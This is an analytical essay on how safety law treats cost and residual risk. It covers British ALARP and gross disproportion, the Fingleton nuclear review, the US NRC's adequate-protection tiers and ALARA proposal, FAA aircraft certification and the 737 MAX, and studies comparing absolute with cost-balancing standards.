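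If Mance was right, the multiplier in the worked example has no clear legal basis. Fingleton reported that lawyers disagree about whether other courts must follow the remark, and noted that some rulings before *Edwards* had also referred only to disproportion, not gross disproportion. The employers in *Baker* won mainly because they had followed the official code, so the court could have reached the same result without settling the point. HSE did not change its approach, and its guide for inspectors, last updated in 2024, still uses gross disproportion. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines from 2001 but did not intend to change the principles behind the three bands.

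### How the duty became a ratchet

Later in 2025, the economist John Fingleton argued that nuclear regulators and operators had come to apply ALARP in a way that only made safety requirements stricter. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked him to find ways to build reactors and submarines faster without compromising safety. His report called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. One of his main examples was ONR's lower target for the radiation dose a plant may give anyone living nearby.

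ONR derived that target from two numbers. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The linear no-threshold model puts the added risk of death at 5 percent per sievert. Dividing the first by the second gives the dose:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts = 0.02 mSv a year

The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, or 130 times as much. Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. The US commission proposes to end the duty to reduce doses once they are below 25 millirem (0.25 mSv).

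By the same arithmetic, the legal limit of 20 mSv for workers corresponds to a risk of one in 1,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit. The public limit of 1 mSv corresponds to one in 20,000, inside the tolerable band. But the 2.6 mSv that people receive anyway would carry a risk of 1.3 in 10,000, which HSE would call unacceptable if an employer imposed it. Fingleton took the comparison with everyday exposure as evidence that the 0.02 mSv target is far too cautious. The comparison doesn't directly show this, because HSE's limits apply to risks that a business imposes on other people, and most of the 2.6 mSv comes from nature and medicine. His better argument is that the model is very uncertain at such low doses, and that the International Commission on Radiological Protection warns against using them to predict numbers of deaths.

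Defenders of the target replied that inspectors use 0.02 mSv only to decide when to stop asking operators to do more. Fingleton answered that ONR's principles describe the lower levels as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so operators and inspectors treat them as goals. ONR had also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, though it acknowledged that its estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

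Good practice can tighten in the same way. Each new reactor comes with a safety case, the operator's written argument that its plant is safe, and inspectors may treat the precautions in the latest one as the starting point for the next. During the assessment of a Japanese design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors cited a rule from Sizewell B that nobody should lift a load of fuel more than 30 centimetres. Unlike Sizewell B, the new reactor had its fuel pool on an upper floor. One suggested solution was a ramp that would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Fingleton judged the alternatives grossly disproportionate and said that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much delay and expense.

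Operators often accept extra safeguards without objecting. The designers of the same reactor added expensive air filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit, the filters lowered a neighbour's yearly risk of death by about one in 200 million. Fingleton found that firms would rather pay for an extra safeguard than argue with the regulator, and that few of them calculate whether a safeguard is worth its cost. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, did object over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved about £94 million and nine months.

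These cases are persuasive evidence of waste, but they don't show that gross disproportion caused it. By Fingleton's account, the factor in nuclear practice is 10 at the upper level of risk and only 1 at the lower, so near 0.02 mSv an operator may already refuse a measure that costs more than it is worth. HSE's guide also calls it a fallacy that ALARP means continually raising standards, and tells inspectors not to enforce a precaution merely because a few employers have adopted it. The ratchet seems to come from people departing from the test, when inspectors treat guidance as a rule and operators don't do Asquith's calculation.

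### What the government has promised

Fingleton recommended changing the test as well as the guidance. Once ministers had defined how much nuclear risk is tolerable, they would direct regulators to treat anything at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. He considered a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred this presumption. He also wanted a new law to replace gross disproportion with proportionality. The law would list factors to consider, including whether a safety measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place. This would allow regulators to consider the value of the power station, whereas Asquith's test weighs only the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it.

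The government accepted the principle of all 47 of his recommendations in November 2025 and published its plans the following March. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) follows him only part of the way on ALARP. It promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, where Fingleton had wanted to drop the term. These are the commitments that bear on the duty:

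| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An independent expert panel defines what "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "intolerable" mean for nuclear risks | June 2026 |
| Ministers consult on a legal definition of "grossly disproportionate" | summer 2026 |
| Ministers finalise that definition | end of 2026 |
| ONR and the Environment Agency publish revised guidance, including ONR's Safety Assessment Principles | December 2026 |
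| Parliament passes any other legislation the reforms need | end of 2027 |

The March document did not change any of the legal tests. Until a definition becomes law, a nuclear operator still has the duty in the 1974 Act, and *Baker* left doubt about what that duty means. HSE's wider review of its ALARP guidelines is separate and covers every industry.

Ministers call the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative, but they have ruled out changing the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits or the Tolerability of Risk framework. The calculation behind the target, a risk of one in a million divided by 5 percent per sievert, will therefore still give 0.02 mSv. The expert panel can give nuclear risks their own definition of "broadly acceptable", or it can keep the number and tell inspectors to stop treating it as a goal. Ministers have promised further action if the result doesn't satisfy them.

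The government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. This could have a larger effect than any definition of "grossly disproportionate", because ONR could then count the benefits of nuclear power when deciding how much safety to require. The legal dose limits would still apply.

### Whether safety can stay the same

Starmer writes in his foreword that the programme "is not deregulation", and Fingleton expects safety to improve as firms concentrate on the largest risks. Ministers have promised that the new definition will maintain the protection of workers and the public. Critics can reply that this denies a trade-off. A measure that costs five times its benefit still reduces risk, so the risk stays higher if the law no longer requires it.

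In the worked example, suppose the company could remove the danger of an explosion for £50,000. With a factor of 10, it must do so, because the cost is less than ten times the £8,200 benefit. Under plain proportionality it may refuse, because the cost exceeds the benefit, and its neighbours would still face a one in 4,000 chance of an accident that kills 20 people. It may be right to accept that chance and spend the money elsewhere, but the neighbours would be less safe than under the factor of 10.

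The claim that a new definition would leave nobody less protected is most believable for measures that do nothing useful or make matters worse, such as some of the changes that inspectors suggested for the Japanese reactor. But the existing test already excuses operators from those measures, so a new definition would save money on them only by giving operators the confidence to refuse. To save more, it would have to excuse measures that do reduce risk. The reformers defend this too, arguing that delay also harms people if Britain burns fossil fuels while it waits for reactors. The government makes this case when it warns that failing to stop climate change would do irreversible damage. That may justify accepting slightly more radiation risk, but doing so would be a trade-off, which is hard to reconcile with a promise that nobody will be less protected.

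## How does pass-fail licensing treat cost and leftover risk?

A British nuclear operator that meets every numerical limit must still consider whether it could reasonably do more, whereas US nuclear law starts with a pass mark. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure that each plant provides "adequate protection" to public health and safety. A plant that meets this standard may run even though some danger remains, but one that falls short cannot have a licence, however badly the region needs its electricity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in a similar way, but its pass mark includes a number.

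### Cost counts only above the floor

Engineers keep finding ways to make reactors safer, so the NRC has to decide which improvements, called backfits, to require at plants it has already licensed. The first backfit rule, in 1970, allowed regulators to require changes that gave substantial additional protection. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident complained that the rule had not made the NRC look systematically at whether older plants needed improvement. Others thought the NRC demanded too much. The head of its reform task force said in 1985 that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. GAO found that NRC staff had raised safety concerns without analysing the costs and benefits in detail, and that utilities felt obliged to meet those concerns.

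The NRC wrote a stricter test in 1985. It would order a backfit only if the change substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost. Its staff had to consider nine factors, including the electricity lost while the plant was shut down, the radiation workers would receive, and the chance that extra equipment would make the plant harder to run safely. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued, arguing that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost in backfit decisions.

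In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and divided the Act into two tiers. The first tier is adequate protection, the minimum for every plant. The NRC must decide what this minimum requires without considering cost, and must then impose it "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty". The second tier, in a separate section of the Act, allows the NRC to demand more than adequate protection. Since the NRC doesn't have to use this power, it may apply a cost-benefit test to decide when to do so.

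The 1985 rule failed because the NRC had told the court that it would ignore cost when enforcing the floor but consider cost when deciding whether to raise it. The judges suspected that the NRC had made the rule vague on purpose, and struck down all of it.

The court found support in a 1973 case about the Maine Yankee plant, in which the NRC's predecessor refused to compare a plant's risks with its benefits, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". The court also cited a 1961 Supreme Court case in which unions opposed a permit to build a reactor because they feared that officials would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent its money. The Supreme Court replied that the company was building at its own risk and that officials could not take the investment into account.

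The NRC cannot lower the adequate-protection floor because of cost, but the floor permits whatever risk the NRC considers acceptable. The D.C. Circuit, citing the Benzene case, said that adequate protection "almost certainly will not" mean zero risk.

Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule had to go back to the NRC, but he thought his colleagues should not have ruled on the floor. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which an expensive safety measure saved some lives while the loss of nuclear power cost many more. He wrote that a law that ignored cost in that situation would be a "suicide pact". He admitted that the scenario was remote and that Congress could amend the Act. Business groups made much the same argument as Williams about air pollution limits in *Whitman*, and it failed there too.

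He also explained why the NRC has to consider cost in the upper tier. Suppose a safety device costs $1 million to include in a new reactor and $50 million to add to an old one, and is worth $10 million in either. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require the device in every reactor, which might close old plants, or in none, which would deny people living near new plants a cheap improvement.

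The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988. As the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has summarised it, cost plays no part when a backfit is needed to:

- bring a plant into compliance with NRC requirements or the operator's written commitments
- ensure adequate protection
- define or redefine what adequate protection means

Any other backfit must still provide a substantial increase in safety that justifies its cost. The same court upheld this version, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

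### The 1986 safety goals

The NRC has never turned adequate protection into a single number. The closest it came was a policy statement in August 1986, which said that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the lives of the people around them. It set two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
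- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes.

About five Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, so the first goal works out to one death per two million people a year. Cancer killed about two in 1,000, so the second goal works out to one per 500,000. The yearly risk that Britain's HSE calls broadly acceptable, one in a million, lies between the two goals.

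Engineers cannot measure risks this small directly, so the NRC's staff use the expected frequency of reactor accidents as a substitute. Their benchmarks are serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years. With about 100 reactors running, core damage at the first benchmark would occur once a century on average.

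These are goals, not licence conditions. The NRC can still judge that a plant that misses one provides adequate protection. The goals matter more in the upper tier, where staff use them to screen out backfits that would reduce an already small risk.

### Who decides what is adequate

The D.C. Circuit noted that adequate protection "is not a self-defining concept". The NRC defines the term, and in doing so decides how much safety to require without a cost test.

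Suppose that most commissioners think a $30 million flood barrier is too expensive to require at every plant. If the barrier is necessary for adequate protection, they cannot reject it because of its cost. But they can find that the plants are adequately protected without it. The barrier then belongs to the upper tier, where they can lawfully reject it if it fails a cost-benefit test. The public record contains a technical judgement followed by a proper analysis, and outsiders cannot tell whether the price influenced the judgement. Commissioners who want an expensive measure can likewise call it necessary for adequate protection and skip the analysis.

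The NRC's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster shows how much depends on the classification. In March 2012 it ordered plants to keep portable equipment that could cool the fuel if a natural disaster knocked out their power. It called this necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. Operators were also recalculating the floods and earthquakes their plants might face, and some of the new estimates were worse than the plants' designers had assumed. A draft rule would have made operators protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement. The majority did not consider it necessary for adequate protection and preferred to deal with plants case by case. Jeff Baran dissented, arguing that plants would have to prepare only for outdated hazards.

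Neither decision proves that commissioners secretly weighed the cost. The difficulty is that the legal test would look the same if they had.

Requirements in the upper tier are also easier to repeal. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The NRC has moved to retire that rule. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), one reason given was that the rule was never needed for adequate protection.

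### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators were more specific. Under the FAA's rule for large aircraft, a system failure that would be catastrophic, usually meaning the loss of the aircraft with many deaths, must be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance interprets this as a chance of about one in a billion, or less, for each hour of flight. Regulators derived the figure from the safety record of earlier aircraft:

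1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes.
2. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours.
3. New designs should do no worse than that.
4. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could each destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them.

In numbers, 0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

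The guidance acknowledges that the 100 was an arbitrary assumption. If a complicated modern aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures and each only just met the limit, the aircraft would pass every test but crash from system failures ten times as often as the regulators intended.

Even an aircraft that matches the assumption carries some leftover risk. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airliners of one model, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, for a total of 75 million hours. One possible failure at the limit has about a 7 percent chance of ever destroying an aircraft in that fleet. With 100 possible failures at the limit, the expected number of crashes is seven or eight.

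A manufacturer cannot excuse a catastrophic failure by showing that a safer system would cost too much. The FAA does consider cost when it writes or changes a rule. A company that updates an old design may also follow some older rules if the newer ones would be "impractical", which is judged by comparing the expense with the gain in safety. Boeing used this provision in 2014 to avoid newer standards for cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX, according to the Seattle Times.

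No manufacturer can test for a failure that occurs once in a billion hours, since that is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts, and the result depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail independently in the same hour is one in ten billion, which is within the limit. But if one failure in every 100 has a cause that disables both, such as a shared software error, the chance rises to about one in ten million, which is 100 times the limit. Partly because these calculations are so sensitive to assumptions about independence, European rules do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its estimated probability. The FAA added the same prohibition to its general rule on aircraft systems in 2024.

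### When the analysis behind a pass is wrong

The maximum allowed probability of a failure depends on how bad the manufacturer thinks it would be. A "major" failure, which makes the crew's work significantly harder, may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people, may happen up to once in ten million. The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to "catastrophic" failures.

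Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. A single sensor can be reliable enough for that category. If Boeing had classified the failure as "catastrophic", it would have needed a design in which one bad sensor could not cause it.

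The assumption about pilots was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause this. In a real failure, the same bad reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. False readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

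The MAX kept its certificate when the analysis turned out to be wrong. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. A new design with that forecast could not have won approval. But for an aircraft already in service, the FAA asks how quickly the owner must correct the danger. It let the MAX keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a fix, then grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. The MAX returned to service from late 2020, with software that compared two sensors and could no longer act repeatedly on one false reading.

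The aviation standard was absolute for an applicant but much more flexible for an aircraft that airlines already owned. The NRC's position is formally stricter because the D.C. Circuit requires it to enforce adequate protection at existing plants regardless of cost, though the NRC must first find that a plant falls short.

### A limit in place of a duty to improve

A plant can pass its safety review and still expose people to radiation that it could easily avoid. The ALARA rule requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for members of the public.

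Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order that criticised the linear no-threshold model, also set a target of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to reconsider ALARA. In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which each of a series of doses triggers a specific precaution. For example, the proposal would keep the existing requirements to train workers who expect to receive more than 100 millirem a year and to monitor the doses of those who expect more than 500.

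| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' yearly dose | 5 rem, with a rarely practical exception | 5 rem, or up to 10 if the five-year total stays within 25 |
| Public's yearly dose | 100 millirem; exceptions up to 500 | 100 millirem; exceptions with no fixed maximum |
| Effluents (radioactive releases to air and water) | 10 millirem a year for air emissions | 25 millirem a year, or more if reductions cost too much, but under 100 |
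| Doses below the limits | as low as reasonably achievable | set precautions, with a cost-benefit test as one accepted method |

The cost-benefit test uses a price of $5,200, in 2014 dollars, for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Suppose a $30,000 shield would spare ten workers 0.4 rem each. That would avoid four person-rem, worth $20,800, so the operator could leave the shield out. In its discussion of effluents, the NRC uses a risk of five fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem. At that rate, $5,200 per person-rem is about $10 million per death avoided.

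The change affects workers more than "up to twice the limit" suggests. A worker who has received one rem in each of the past four years would have 21 of the 25 rem left, so an employer could authorise 10 rem this year and another 10 next year. At the same risk per rem, those two years would add about one percentage point to the worker's chance of dying of cancer. Current rules already allow 10 rem in a year under an exception for planned special exposures, but the employer must check the worker's lifetime record, and these extra doses may not exceed 25 rem over the worker's lifetime. No operator has used that exception since it took effect under the 1991 rules. The new procedure requires only a five-year record, though it excludes minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy.

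The International Commission on Radiological Protection also recommends averaging doses over five years, but it limits the average to 2 rem a year, with no more than 5 rem in any single year. An American worker could therefore receive in one year what the international commission would allow over five years. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, told Nuclear News that she did not see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure (*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026).

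For effluents, the NRC calculated that exposure to 10 millirem a year for 70 years would cause fatal cancer in 3.5 people per 10,000, and that 25 millirem a year would cause it in almost nine. The NRC considers both numbers small compared with the ordinary risk of dying of cancer, and it thinks the model may exaggerate the effect of low doses. But both are higher than the one in 10,000 that the EPA presumes acceptable for toxic air pollutants. This matters legally because the EPA has relied on the NRC's limit to find that nuclear sites' air emissions leave an "ample margin of safety". The NRC believes that 25 millirem could still support that finding. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT, 2026) reported that David Garmon, an NRC staff member, told a public meeting that operators would have to keep monitoring their effluents "down to zero". The 25 millirem figure would determine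 when they had to submit reports.

The NRC's main reason for dropping ALARA is that people stopped asking whether a reduction was reasonable. Operators feared enforcement and came to believe they had to adopt any available way of lowering a dose. Many now spend far more than $5,200 to avoid a person-rem. The NRC considered restating what "reasonable" meant, but concluded a clarification would not last. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects few changes at existing large reactors. He told McDermott that clearer rules could help companies designing new, smaller ones.

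This is close to Fingleton's complaint about the British duty, and the evidence of overspending is credible. But in 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that operators only had to take reasonable measures, not reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC says this description is still correct. It changed its policy after a presidential order. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, noted that the NRC had received little new evidence about the linear model since its earlier review.

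The expected savings are modest, at about $10.5 million a year by the NRC's estimate: $9.53 million for industry, $704,000 for the NRC itself and $244,000 for state regulators. The nuclear engineer Amir Bahadori called the industry's savings "quite small" and said they could disappear if workers asked for higher pay to accept more radiation. At the dollar value the NRC assigns to each person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year across everyone exposed would cancel the whole saving. That increase would be expected to cause one extra cancer death a year.

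The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) objected that the draft analysis treats extra exposure as a benefit without calculating its size. Higher doses can save an operator money, for instance by letting it finish a repair with fewer workers. But an analysis that counts those savings should also subtract the harm the radiation causes.

It is harder to predict whether doses will rise towards the limits. The NRC says that existing programmes will comply with the new rule and that operators may keep doing more than it requires. It also admits that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limits, because of precautions generally based on ALARA. Public doses have also been low. An EPA study of 412 nuclear facilities found that most exposed nobody to more than one millirem a year through the air, and none exceeded 10. Most operators were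 well inside the limits, so something other than the limits was keeping their emissions down.

Operators would still have reasons to keep doses low. Bahadori pointed out that tiny emissions make it easy to rebut claims that a plant is harming its neighbours. The risk of doses drifting upward is probably greatest at new reactors, whose designers can leave out shielding or filters from the start. Adding them later would cost much more, so a design based on the weaker rule could keep doses higher for decades.

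The two-tier reading of the Act makes ALARA easier to remove. The NRC maintains that the 100 millirem limit is enough for adequate protection of the public. If so, any duty to reduce doses further belongs to the upper tier, where the NRC may consider cost and need not act. Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to 20 millirem a year and could halve that for a few thousand dollars. ALARA would normally require the improvement. Under the NRC's proposal, the plant could ignore it without doing any analysis, because the dose is below 25 millirem. Nieh is right that the proposal leaves the public limit at 100 millirem (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Proposes Modernization of Radiation Protection Rules, Reaffirms Current Safety Standards*, 2026), but the neighbour would lose the protection that ALARA had provided below that limit.

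The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026, when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) described the NRC's plans. The public comment period closed on 31 August, and the NRC had said in July that it expected to finish the rule in the coming months. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

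## Do absolute standards protect people better than balancing does?

The best test would put one hazard under an absolute standard in some places and a balancing standard in others, then compare deaths and costs. No study has done this. Laws differ in the hazards they cover as well as in how they treat cost, so researchers have relied on weaker comparisons.

### One law before and after a court ruling

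The closest comparison comes from the old law on toxic air pollutants. In 1987 the Vinyl Chloride ruling stopped the EPA from weighing costs until it had reached an acceptable level of risk. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) examined the agency's choices for 40 sources of four pollutants. The sources included uranium mines and plants that turn coal into coke. The EPA had estimated the cost of each possible limit and the number of cancers it would prevent. The researchers inferred from the agency's choices how much it was implicitly willing to spend to prevent one case.

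Before the ruling, the implied figure was about $15 million in 1989 dollars. Afterwards, it stayed the same for sources that exposed nobody to a lifetime risk above one in 10,000. For riskier sources, it rose above $200 million, and cost no longer had a clear effect on the EPA's choices.

The study's data also allow a rough estimate of how much protection the stricter test added. They cover 24 sources on which the EPA made decisions in 1989 and 1990. The EPA required cuts at eight of them, which cost $155 million a year and prevented about 4.1 cancers a year by its own estimates. If it had instead required every reduction that cost up to $15 million per cancer prevented, the cuts would have cost $20 million a year and prevented about 2.7 cancers. The stricter test therefore prevented about 1.4 more cancers a year, at a cost of roughly $94 million each.

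Those averages hide large risks to particular people. Where companies loaded benzene for transport, the most exposed neighbour faced a lifetime cancer risk of six in 1,000. The EPA's limit cut this to four in 100,000, at a cost of $33 million per cancer prevented. If the agency had still been willing to spend only $15 million per cancer prevented, it would have left that neighbour at the higher risk.

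A few hazards appear in both periods. In 1984 the EPA required no controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, although the most exposed neighbour faced a risk of one in 1,000. In 1989 it required controls that brought the maximum risk down to one in 10,000. It required no controls on coal-fired power stations in either year, since their neighbours' risk was already below one in 10,000 and controls would have cost over $4 billion a year to prevent at most one cancer. These pairs of decisions are too few to settle the question, and the EPA had revised its risk estimates between them.

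Van Houtven and Cropper also studied two laws that require balancing. The EPA's decisions implied that it was willing to spend about $49 million to avoid one case of cancer from asbestos, and $51 million to avoid one among workers who apply pesticides. Both figures are more than three times what it had been willing to spend per case on air pollution before 1987. For cancers caused by pesticide residues in food, the figure was below $100,000. A balancing law can therefore produce very expensive rules or almost no protection, depending on how officials weigh costs and benefits.

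### The cost-per-life tables

Critics of strict rules usually cite evidence on cost-effectiveness instead. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to limits on factory emissions, and calculated the cost of each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

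In a 1996 study of 185 of these measures, Tengs and John Graham estimated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year, without spending more, by moving its money to the cheapest ways of saving lives. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder" and cited the figure in testimony for regulatory reform.

Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the EPA's record and found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study had never taken effect. Tengs and Graham nevertheless treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly or fully in use, which let them reallocate, on paper, money that companies may never have spent. The EPA had never proposed the most expensive measure in the 1995 table, a control on chloroform from paper mills, at $99 billion per year of life saved.

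Over half of the 60,200 lives came from changes in medicine, which had little to do with safety law, and less than 2 percent came from moving money between EPA programmes. Heinzerling also objected that the tables left out non-fatal illness and damage to wildlife, and that future years of life were discounted at 5 percent a year. At that rate, a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year, which makes cancer prevention look expensive.

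Tengs's *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002) defended the conclusion that moving money to cheaper measures would save more lives. According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs said that experts had judged that some firms were using the controls voluntarily, and that medical and safety measures also had benefits the study left out. Heinzerling replied that Tengs still had not said which controls the experts meant. Companies seldom voluntarily spend millions of dollars per life saved, so this part of the 1996 estimate is hard to accept without the data.

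Other tables have similar selection problems. *Why We Should Discount* recounted that in 1986 the White House economist John Morrall judged about half of 44 regulations unsound because they cost more than $26.8 million per life saved, in 1998 dollars. A later table from OMB, the White House budget office, covered ten rules from 1995 to 2000, and the one on toxic emissions from oil refineries had a negative net cost.

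The tables show that some proposals to control toxic substances were extremely poor value, but not that absolute standards were responsible. Of the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study, 31 were asbestos bans proposed under a balancing law. Another 50 came from the old air law, under which the EPA had weighed costs for years. Many of the worst entries were proposals that officials had already rejected.

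### Whether strict rules lead to few rules

A strict law might protect fewer people if it makes rules so hard to issue that the agency issues hardly any. John Mendeloff made this argument about workplace exposure limits in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988). A very low limit is expensive to meet, so companies fight it. The agency then spends years gathering evidence on one substance while hundreds of others go unregulated. Sunstein extended the argument to other agencies in *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990).

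Suppose an agency has the staff to defend either one strict rule that prevents ten deaths a year or five milder rules that prevent six each. Together, the milder rules would prevent 30 deaths a year, 20 more than the strict one. The argument depends on the milder rules being easier to issue.

Toxic air pollutants are the standard example. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) reports that the EPA listed eight pollutants between 1970 and 1990 and finished standards for seven. Since Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and switched to technology-based limits, the agency has issued standards for more than 230 categories of polluter. The seven early standards left most of the problem unsolved. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* estimated that toxic air pollution might still cause 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths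 a year.

This supports Mendeloff's account of the delay. But Congress did not replace the health test with a balancing standard, since officials may not weaken the 1990 law's minimum controls on grounds of cost. The new rules were easier to write mainly because officials had less to prove before requiring a reduction.

The timing of the court ruling also complicates the argument. In Van Houtven and Cropper's data, the EPA made decisions on only ten sources between 1975 and 1986, compared with 24 in the two years after it adopted the stricter test. The number rose partly because the ruling led the agency to reconsider earlier decisions, but the stricter test did not stop it from acting.

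OSHA tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy in 1989, when it set limits for 428 substances in a single rule. It relied largely on limits that industry and professional bodies already recommended. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992. Although the limits were milder, OSHA still had to show that each substance posed a significant risk and that each limit was feasible, and the court found that it had not.

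### Asbestos under a balancing law

The Toxic Substances Control Act should have produced many more rules than it did if strict wording were the main cause of inaction. It allowed the EPA to restrict chemicals already in use that posed an "unreasonable risk", and required the agency to consider the economic effects. The EPA chose asbestos as a test case. This heat-resistant, fibrous mineral causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen.

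The EPA announced its plans in 1979, held hearings, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The value varied enormously from product to product, as these examples from Van Houtven and Cropper show, in 1989 dollars:

| Banned product | Cost of ban | Cancers avoided | Cost per cancer avoided |
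|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement drum brake linings | $13.9 million | 136 | $100,000 |
| Replacement disc brake pads | $5.7 million | 23 | $240,000 |
| Asbestos-cement pipe | $178.5 million | 4 | $45 million |
| Asbestos-cement shingles | $31.7 million | 0.4 | $77 million |
| Automatic transmission parts | $200,000 | 0.0004 | $500 million |

Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit set the ban aside in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The agency had compared a total ban with doing nothing more, but had not calculated how many lives warning labels or tighter workplace controls would save. It had also counted benefits for only 13 years, then used the uncounted later benefits to defend expensive parts of the ban. The court said unquantified benefits could decide a close case but could not serve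 as a "trump card".

The EPA asked the Fifth Circuit (1992) to clarify whether the agency could ban products that companies had already abandoned. Bans on several of these products and on new uses survived, but brakes, pipe and most other products remained legal.

Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used EPA archives to dispute the usual conclusion that balancing defeated the EPA's asbestos ban. The White House budget office had wanted OSHA to handle asbestos, and the EPA had refused to quantify many health effects or put a money value on lives. Rothschild concluded that the EPA already had the information to show that the ban's benefits justified its cost.

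The product figures support part of this argument. Among the bans for which the EPA had complete estimates, the 14 cheapest each cost less than $7 million per cancer avoided. Together they accounted for 93 percent of the cancers avoided and only 9 percent of the cost. An agency that followed a cost-benefit test could have kept nearly all the protection and dropped the bans on pipe and shingles. It would still have had to compare the bans with weaker controls and answer the court's questions about substitute brakes.

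According to Rothschild, the EPA never again attempted to ban an existing chemical under the original Act. Other countries did ban asbestos, including Britain, which prohibited the last type in 1999 despite its general duty to weigh cost against risk. A ban is possible under balancing, but a court can make it very hard to defend by demanding a detailed comparison.

Since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the EPA must decide without considering cost whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It still considers cost when it chooses how to remove that risk, but it no longer has to prove that its choice is the least burdensome. Rothschild thought Democrats had misread the asbestos case and conceded too much for the change by accepting tighter limits on the states' own chemical laws.

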